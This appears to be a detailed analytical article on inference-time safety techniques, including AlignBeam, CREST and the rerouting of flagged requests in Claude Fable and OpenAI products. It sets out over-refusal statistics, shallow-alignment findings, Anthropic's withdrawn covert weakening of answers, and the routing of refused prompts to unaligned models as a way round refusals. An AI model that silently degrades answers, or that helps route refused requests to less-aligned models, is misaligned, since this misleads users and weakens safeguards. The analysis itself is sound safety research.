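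2. The software extends each candidate one token at a time, always adding the token with the highest mixed probability, until each has six tokens.
3. The specialist completes all three candidates alone. A judge model, which is a second copy of the anchor, rates each for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the software returns the least harmful.

If a candidate opens with a stock refusal, the software cuts it off after about two dozen tokens, because base models have never learned what should follow a refusal and tend to make things up.

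The mixed score of a token t is

α × p_anchor(t) + (1 − α) × p_specialist(t)

where α sets the anchor's influence and is normally 0.5. The software computes this score only for the anchor's 50 most probable tokens, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. A token outside those 50 can't appear in the opening, however probable the specialist finds it.

The two vocabularies divide text differently, so the software turns each of the anchor's tokens into plain text and splits that text using the specialist's vocabulary. The result is usually a single token. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens become several tokens, and the default version drops these.

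The table shows one step for a harmful request, with invented probabilities and an anchor that proposes only four tokens.

| First token | Anchor | Specialist | Mixed score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 46.9% |
| "Sure" | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.320 | 40.0% |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 13.1% |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.06 | splits in two | dropped | – |
| "Step" | not proposed | 0.30 | – | – |

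Each of the three remaining tokens starts a candidate. "I" will probably lead to "I cannot", because the anchor also influences the next five tokens. The candidate that begins with "Sure" may become a harmful answer, which the judge should reject.

Averaging probabilities works better than multiplying them when the specialist hardly ever refuses. In the earlier example of emulated fine-tuning, the specialist gave "No" a probability of 0.1%, and multiplying raised it to only about 9%. Averaging the same specialist with the same aligned model gives 48%.

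### Results for five models

The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused with AlignBeam, with the percentage-point gain over the unmodified model in brackets.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 94.4% (+76.9) | 79.6% (+64.6) | 61.4% (+50.5) | 19.7% (+6.4) |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 94.8% (+65.2) | 79.6% (+56.2) | 65.7% (+10.5) | 33.2% (−9.5) |
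| MedLlama-3-8B | 91.7% (+51.5) | 78.4% (+61.6) | 63.2% (+45.2) | 16.2% (+2.1) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 80.6% (+69.4) | 63.5% (+50.9) | 45.0% (+31.8) | 15.0% (+3.5) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.8% (+3.9) | 80.8% (+19.1) | 63.4% (+23.9) | 20.9% (+4.8) |

Average refusal across the five models rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench. The average AdvBench gain is larger without Qwen3-8B-Base, which shares the anchor's vocabulary and already refused 91.9% of those requests by itself. For the other four models, the average rose from 24.6% to 90.4%.

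AlignBeam raised the average share of harmless responses on the two sets by 32 points, from 63.6% to 95.3%, according to the HarmBench classifier. This was less than the 53-point rise in refusals. Many of the unmodified models' responses were incoherent and so already harmless. With AlignBeam, about 10% of the maths model's responses were still harmful, compared with 3% to 4% for the other models.

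The method also worked on a larger model and on harmful requests in a specialist's own field. With the same 3-billion-parameter anchor, Llama-3.1-70B refused 87.3% of AdvBench requests, up from 16.4%. On 900 harmful medical requests, many in clinical language, Llama Guard rated 96.8% of the medical model's responses safe, up from 77.3%.

Task accuracy fell by 0.4 points in both tests, from 77.0% to 76.6% for the maths model on GSM8K and from 13.1% to 12.7% for the medical model on exam questions. But Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive instruction for the anchor, so the effect on accuracy in the setting that produced the refusal results is unknown. The medical score is also weak evidence, because random guessing on questions with four or five options would score higher.

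The default setting made responses about five to six and a half times slower, mainly because the specialist writes three answers. With one candidate, three mixed tokens and no judge, responses were about two times slower, and the researchers estimate that about 80% of the safety gain remained.

The extra candidates may not be worth the computation. In a test with six mixed tokens, the researchers removed the judge and returned the candidate with the best mixed score. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 97.9% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% with the judge.

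### Disguised requests and over-refusal

AlignBeam raised average refusal only from 19.5% to 21.0% on WildJailbreak, whose requests are longer and more disguised. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the harm in these cases appears after the mixed opening. However, the maths model's refusal rate rose by only 3.5 points, even though the anchor influenced the first 20 tokens of its answers.

A more likely explanation is that the anchor often fails to recognise the disguised requests. When the researchers applied AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already aligned, its WildJailbreak score fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. The score of the version fine-tuned on wealth-management conversations fell from 81.4% to 62.9%. In both cases the anchor seems to have overridden a model that handled these requests better.

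With AlignBeam, the finance model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak requests fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. The paper attributes the fall to a change in wording, in which the anchor's polite refusals replaced cautionary phrases that the phrase count had picked up. It claims that the answers became safer. The classifier's scores don't support this, since they also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

Over-refusal roughly doubled. Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 11.0%, and 26% of those in JailbreakBench, up from 10%. Llama Guard, used as a filter on the same model, refused more than a third of the harmless requests in each set but also blocked more of the harmful ones.

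The paper also counts a rise in refusals on XSTest, from 5.6% to 40.0%, as over-refusal. This is misleading because 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, so a perfect model would refuse 44%. The paper similarly treats OR-Bench's toxic requests as harmless, although Cui and colleagues included them as requests that a model should refuse.

### Why a short opening can be enough

AlignBeam relies on the finding that harmlessness training mostly affects the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this by comparing the token probabilities of aligned models and their base models on harmful answers. They also made base models start each response with a refusal. The most effective wording reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The base models had already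 learned in pre-training that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

Conversely, when a response already began with harmful text, aligned models continued it harmfully more than half of the time. Qi and colleagues attribute this to training. People rarely write examples in which a response starts to help and then refuses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

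Chawla and colleagues tested the idea by changing how many tokens the anchor influenced in Llama-3.1-8B, with α at 0.85. The last column shows over-refusal.

| Mixed tokens | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.5% | 13.8% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 0 (three candidates and a judge) | 30.4% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 60.0% | 22.7% |
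| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 68.2% | 32.4% |

Most of the gain on the other two harmful sets came from the first three tokens, as it did on AdvBench. Going from 10 tokens to 20 added little on AdvBench and nothing on HarmBench, but raised over-refusal by nine points.

With six mixed tokens, the maths model often complied after refusing. Mixing 20 tokens made this less common but didn't stop it, and the phrase count still includes such responses as refusals. The safety tests also cut off every response at 150 tokens, so they would have missed any harmful text after that point.

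A different translation rule also helped the maths model. When an anchor token split into several tokens in the specialist's vocabulary, this rule kept the first of them instead of dropping the anchor token. The change raised refusal on AdvBench from 80.6% to 93.8% and left accuracy on GSM8K the same.

These results show that a good opening is often enough to produce a refusal, but alignment training can also affect later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as mostly affecting the first few tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), however, a staged training method lowered the log-probability of the 20th to 100th tokens in harmful answers by an average of 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for the baseline training.

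Ordinary aligned models may also detect harm late in an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn brought out a clear internal signal of harm, which grew stronger as a harmful answer went on. A system can use this signal to stop the answer at any point.

### What the anchor contributes

Chawla and colleagues tested how much the anchor's alignment contributes by replacing the anchor with a base model of the same size. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, down from 94.4%, and 52.1% of HarmBench requests, down from 79.6%. They attribute the difference of about 25 points to the anchor's alignment and the rest of the gain to the search over three candidates.

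The depth experiment contradicts the second part. Using three candidates and a judge, without any mixed tokens, raised AdvBench refusal by only 13 points, whereas using the base anchor raised it by 52. The base anchor probably supplied many of the refusals itself, since Qwen3-8B-Base, a later model in the same family, refuses most AdvBench requests. The safety instruction may have helped too, since even the aligned anchor refused only 66.5% of HarmBench requests without it, compared with 80.2% with it.

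A weak anchor can make a system refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the specialist, a system with a 7-billion-parameter anchor refused 94.6% of HarmBench requests and 40.0% of XSTest prompts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter anchor, it refused 70.7% and 78.9%. Even if the second system refused every unsafe XSTest prompt, it must also have refused at least 62% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the quality of an anchor's alignment matters more than its size, but these two anchors differ in both.

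Anchors from other model families can work too. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, the classifier labeled 97% to nearly 100% of responses to AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless. The phrase count found refusals in only 7% to 15% of them, probably because its list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't".

### Whether one model can lend its alignment to another

Chawla and colleagues conclude that alignment can be "loaned at inference time" and isn't an intrinsic property of a model's weights. Their results support the first claim, within limits. The second claim goes too far, because the refusals still depend on the anchor's weights. Anyone who runs the specialist alone still gets an unaligned model.

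Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide separate support in *Well Begun is Half Done*. They had an aligned 3-billion-parameter model draft the start of each response and a much larger base model continue it. The length of the opening varied because the large model took over once it could predict the draft well enough, when the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the last six tokens reached 0.8.

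To test for harmlessness, a separate model compared the responses with reference answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share judged better than the reference rose from 47.7% to 98.5%, and two other base models improved about as much. Accuracy on maths and programming stayed the same or rose slightly. The handover usually came early on maths problems and later on open-ended requests. On the harmlessness test, the small model could write up to 512 tokens, the maximum length of a whole response, so it may have written much of some answers.

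The anchor mainly determines how the specialist's answer begins. Its mistakes carry over too, including refusing too often and failing to recognise disguised requests. The specialist must also be able to continue a refusal, which the maths model often couldn't. Chawla and colleagues tested only single requests of up to 200 tokens, so it is unclear how well the method works in longer conversations. They also didn't test it against attackers who adapted to it.

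### When the small model begins and the large one continues

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite arrangement to save time. A model with 28 million parameters, small enough for a smartwatch, writes the first four to eight words of an answer, and a large model in the cloud, such as Qwen3-235B, writes the rest. The user sees the first words immediately, so the large model can't withdraw them.

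The researchers tried this on 80 requests that a model should not answer. The small model explicitly refused 31. Of the other 49, the large model steered 33 towards a harmless response, such as a refusal or a safer alternative. The remaining 16, or 20% of the total, got neither an explicit refusal nor a harmless response.

The paper describes only ordinary chat training for the small model, so its refusals probably come from refusals in the chat data. The large model's record is harder to judge because the researchers don't report how many of the 80 requests it would have answered alone. Some of the 16 failures may be unrelated to the opening.

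The design makes refusal harder for the large model. Under its instructions, it must complete the small model's fragment and must not "mention, quote, evaluate, or negate the opener". An additional instruction lets it correct a bad opener, but one version forbids blunt negation. If the small model has begun to explain how to do something harmful, a clear refusal has to contradict that opener. For safety, the large model should be free to do so, even if the result reads awkwardly.

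An unaligned model's opening therefore puts an aligned model at a disadvantage, as the findings of Qi and colleagues would suggest, but a capable aligned model can often recover. Cheng and colleagues also found that, on ordinary requests, the large model had to correct longer openings more often, with corrections to 3.7% of four-word openings and 16.4% of 16-word ones.

### Steering a specialist's internal representations

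Mixing probabilities for only a few tokens also protects the specialist's skill, which can suffer when a general model guides the whole answer. In tests of whole-answer guidance by Gan and colleagues, Mathstral-7B solved 79.0% of GSM8K problems alone and about 76% with three of the four guides, but only 27.7% with the fourth, Qwen3-8B. In 61.3% of the outputs guided by Qwen3-8B, the correct answer appeared, but the guide kept the specialist writing past it and a later number was counted as the final answer.

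Their alternative, CREST, which they published in August 2026, leaves the token probabilities alone and changes the vectors inside the specialist. The guide can come from another model family. A one-time set-up uses 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts to fit a matrix W that translates the guide's vectors into the specialist's. Each request then goes through three steps:

1. The specialist writes up to 15 tokens without help. The software compares the resulting vector with the specialist's typical vectors for safe and unsafe prompts to get a threat score.
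2. If the score is below a threshold, the specialist continues normally. Otherwise, the software calculates a safety direction d from the guide, pointing from the specialist's draft towards a safe response.
3. For the next 50 tokens, the software changes the vector h at one layer of the specialist to h + αρWd. Here α grows with the threat score, and ρ adjusts for the usual length of the specialist's vectors. The specialist then finishes alone.

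With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide, the share of insecure code from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 18% to 14%. The paper's headline improvement of 22.2% is this four-point drop divided by 18%. Mathstral's score on XSTest rose from 92% to 96%, and MedGemma's refusal rate on unsafe medical queries stayed at 99%. Steering changed accuracy on programming, maths and medical questions by at most one point and made responses 1.3 times slower. Stronger steering cut insecure code to 10% but lowered programming accuracy by three points.

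The choice of guide made some difference. All three guides tested reduced insecure code, but with Gemma-2-9B as the guide, the maths model scored 91% on XSTest, slightly worse than without steering.

Automated judges' ratings, too, can depend heavily on how an answer begins. When the researchers trimmed the first few tokens of the medical responses before judging them, the score with CREST fell from 99% to 96%. In 17 of the 24 responses that then seemed less safe than the original model's, the trimming had removed the refusal itself.

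There is much less evidence about refusal for CREST than for AlignBeam. The insecure-code test doesn't measure refusal, and the medical model had almost no room to improve. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks or a specialist that rarely refuses, such as DeepSeek-Math. The threat score could fail there for the same reason as SPECTRA, because the model's own vectors may barely differ between safe and unsafe prompts.

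## Products that switch models when a request is flagged

AlignBeam and similar methods let an aligned model shape the words of a specialist's answer. Some commercial products take a simpler approach: when a guard model flags a request, a different model answers it. Anthropic's Claude Fable models work this way, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026.

Every model in these products has had harmlessness training. The products switch models to withhold the stronger model's skills, which could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

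### What triggers a switch in Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that serve as guard models. According to Anthropic's launch post, when the classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead of Fable. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model to a small group of cyber defenders as Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. The two products refuse different requests even though they run on the same model.

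The classifiers check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text the user never typed, such as a web page about malware that Fable found in a search, can therefore cause a switch.

The replacement model depends on the subject of the flagged request. The table covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and two Opus models that have their own classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes those classifiers.

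| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Development of leading language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The biology category includes much of virology, toxicology and drug design. The third category is narrower and covers tasks such as designing AI chips or building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines.

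The last category covers attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning. Competitors can use this text for distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. At launch, requests flagged as distillation fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, with no fallback.

A later Anthropic post sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They should let through ordinary work such as debugging and secure coding.

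The two users from the first section both want a program that encrypts files. If the extortionist mentions the hospital and the ransom, the classifier should flag the request and Opus 4.8 should then refuse it. If the classifier flags the backup request by mistake, Opus 4.8 can still write the program. The second model therefore decides whether a flagged user gets an answer, and if it wrongly answers a harmful request, it does so with less skill than the first model.

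### The second model's safeguards

When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps automatically run it again on the Opus model, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger another switch, because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

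Opus can also block the request. The user can then edit it and try again. People with legitimate work in security or the life sciences can apply to verification programmes that give them looser safeguards.

The replacement model has to be clearly weaker in the subject of the flagged request, or the switch achieves little. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this as the reason for using Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so can help a malicious user less. The newer Opus 5.5 would be a poor choice because it scored 82.6% without safeguards in a protein-design test, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5 has its own biology classifiers and also falls back to Opus 5.

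The launch tests are better evidence about the classifiers than about the whole product. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but the company ran these tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result doesn't show how much help a user would have got from Opus.

An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests it was sent, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The tester also rated Fable 5's safeguards as more robust than those of Opus 4.8. Flagged requests therefore go to a model, Opus 4.8, that is less capable but somewhat easier to misuse.

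### What developers receive

Developers who call Fable through Anthropic's API don't get a fallback unless they configure one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request otherwise returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually names the flagged category, such as "cyber" or "bio". It contains no text if the classifier acts before Fable has written anything.

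The response has the status code for success, so monitoring software that counts errors won't detect it. An application that doesn't check the stop reason might show its user a blank answer.

Developers can ask the API to retry on the model that Anthropic recommends for the category, or specify up to three models to try in order. For Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted targets, both of which are aligned.

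If the retry fails, the API returns a refusal. It returns the first model's refusal if the second model is overloaded, and the last model's refusal if every model on the list declines.

The API retries a request with another model only when a classifier has blocked it, not when Fable itself declines it because of its training. Anthropic distinguishes the two cases, although both produce the same stop reason.

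A classifier sometimes interrupts Fable partway through an answer. If the application shows text to the user as the model writes it, the second model continues from Fable's partial answer. If the application waits for the complete answer, the API discards the partial text and the second model answers from the beginning.

The fresh start is probably better for refusal, because the aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested often continued a harmful opening. Those models were much older, and Opus has classifiers as well as training, so the difference may be small.

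Fallback needs extra care in systems with an orchestrator. The setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs, so developers have to configure each of those calls separately. If a developer forgets, flagged requests in those calls are still refused, but no fallback model answers them. A more serious weakness is that a sub-agent's classifier, like the sub-agent itself, may receive only a harmless-looking fragment of a harmful task.

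Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all traffic to Mythos-class models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This detection happens after the fact and doesn't stop the individual steps of an attack.

### How often the classifiers intervene

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and a security researcher would see far more switches than someone drafting letters. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work.

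The high rate is partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At first, the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests.

Fallback makes a wide margin easier to accept, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from Opus instead of Fable. A company can then set its classifier to flag more requests, and so miss fewer harmful ones, without burdening legitimate users more than if it flagged fewer requests and refused them. However, customers with the hardest work may have chosen Fable because its answers are better than Opus's.

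Anthropic has changed which requests are flagged several times. In June 2026, it added a classifier to stop a reported method of bypassing the cyber safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging. The gain in safety was probably small, since Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

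In August, Anthropic reported that a later update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For the next version, *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Neither reduction measures accuracy alone. The Fable 5.1 post also describes the cyber figure as a 60% cut in false positives, but part of the cut came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. The August post applies the biology figure to all biology-related fallbacks, while the Fable 5.1 post applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures are also relative, so an 85% cut could mean a fall from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 1% to 0.15%.

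Anthropic counts a flagged request as a false positive only if it falls outside the range the classifier is supposed to block, which is a narrower category than over-refusal. If a virologist with a legitimate question about a dangerous virus gets an answer from Opus 5, the classifier has worked as intended, even though the request was harmless.

This helps to explain how blocked requests are billed. Customers normally pay nothing when a classifier blocks a request before any output, but since September 2026 at the latest they have paid for such blocks in biology, language-model development and reasoning extraction. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories but gives no figures. Professional biologists may still find that Fable regularly declines their work and that they pay for the blocked requests.

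### The dispute over hidden safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that users could not see. It weakened the model's answers to requests related to the development of leading AI models, without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

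Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else.

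Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to develop because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could target a narrower set of requests, which it said allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

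An attacker who sees that a request was blocked can keep rewording it until a version gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests around the harmful ones. A silent safeguard gives the attacker much less feedback.

But the silence affects legitimate users too. Researchers who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a classifier has intervened, so they can't report the mistake, rephrase the request or switch to another model. Anthropic's low false-positive estimate was also hard for others to check. In research, a subtly weakened answer may do more damage than a refusal, because the user may rely on it.

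Hidden weakening also makes refusal harder to measure. A weakened answer contains no refusal phrase, and a judge may see it as an ordinary poor attempt. An outside tester would then record the safeguard as a lack of ability.

By September, Anthropic listed language-model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Making the safeguard visible therefore doesn't seem to have required a very broad classifier, although the two versions can't be compared without published figures. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

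### From rerouting to blocking at OpenAI

OpenAI had introduced a similar switch four months before Fable. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability, a level at which the company's internal rules require extra safeguards. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

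OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool told users about the rerouting, though the API logs also showed the name of the model that answered.

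The switch probably preserved refusal. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as a version of GPT-5.2 in the system card's tests of disallowed content in conversation. The loss of capability is less certain. A related coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of professional hacking challenges and scored 87% to its 90% on a test of exploiting web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short mainly in carrying out operations consistently. OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for GPT-5.2, the model that took over.

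The safeguard assessed accounts as well as requests. A developer whose account it restricted could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack. An identity check can help to tell the two apart, whereas a stricter classifier would block both.

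OpenAI no longer describes an automatic switch for its newer models. According to its help page about GPT-5.6, a flagged request goes through an additional safety check while the user waits. The answer then continues, or the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. Users may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't have this check but remains subject to OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI says the check will not switch models silently.

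If someone sends many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may also temporarily check every request from their account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. This may catch a harmful project spread over many small requests, but it also slows down a security professional's unrelated work.

For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, OpenAI relied more on the model's own refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Classifiers can also slow, pause or stop a task, but the post doesn't mention passing it to a weaker model.

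This approach also produces false alarms. Before the release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. With no automatic fallback, such a mistake can leave the user without an answer.

For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", and a temporary loss of access to OpenAI's most cyber-capable models. If a developer's software doesn't identify its individual users to OpenAI, one user's behaviour can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

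### Retrying a refusal on another model

A developer who receives a refusal from Anthropic or OpenAI can send the same request to any other model, including one that the provider would never have chosen. The effect depends on whether the second model is aligned. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the first model or its classifiers decline, and b the share of those that the second model answers. Then

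share of harmful requests answered = (1 − r) + r × b

Unlike a filter, which can only reduce the number of harmful answers, retrying a request with a second model can only increase that number or leave it unchanged, because a harmful request succeeds if either model answers it.

The table applies this to 1,000 harmful requests, using the first section's invented answer rates of 5% for an aligned chat model and 80% for an unaligned code specialist. The first model is aligned in every row.

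| What happens after a refusal | Answers from the first model | Answers from the second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange ends | 50 | – | 50 |
| Retry on another aligned model | 50 | 48 | 98 |
| Retry on the code specialist | 50 | 760 | 810 |

The specialist alone would have given 800 harmful answers. Putting an aligned model in front of it has not made the system safer, even though that model refuses 95% of harmful requests.

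The calculation assumes that the second model answers refused requests as often as any others. This is too pessimistic for an aligned model, because two aligned models tend to refuse the same bluntly worded requests. The true total in the second row would be closer to 50. This overlap therefore helps in a fallback, although it weakens a stack of filters. An unaligned specialist refuses almost nothing, so overlap does little to reduce its total.

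The comparison also depends on how capable the second model is, as well as how many harmful answers it gives. Anthropic accepts that Opus may answer some requests that its classifiers kept from Fable, because Opus can do less with them, and Opus can still refuse. An unaligned specialist wouldn't refuse, and it may be more capable than the first model if it is better at writing the code in question. If it is much worse, many of its harmful answers won't work, as with the weaker models that Jones and colleagues tested.

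Developers have an understandable reason to retry refused requests on a specialist model. Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its aligned model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It then refuses 950 harmful requests and 1,980 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the retries would help a legitimate user, and the developer may hear only from those users. But harmful requests make up 32% of what the specialist receives, compared with 1% of the original traffic, and the specialist is the model least likely to refuse them.

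The security company MindFort lists a feature called *Red Team Router* as coming soon. It would automatically resend refused prompts to models built for offensive security work.

A developer could also accidentally build a system that sends refused requests to an unaligned model. Many applications keep a backup model in case the main one fails. Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, so software that switches models only on errors won't send those requests to the backup. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" code is an error, so software that sends every failed request to the backup would also send requests refused with that code. If the backup is an unaligned specialist, the developer has to explicitly exclude safety refusals from the retry rule to prevent this.
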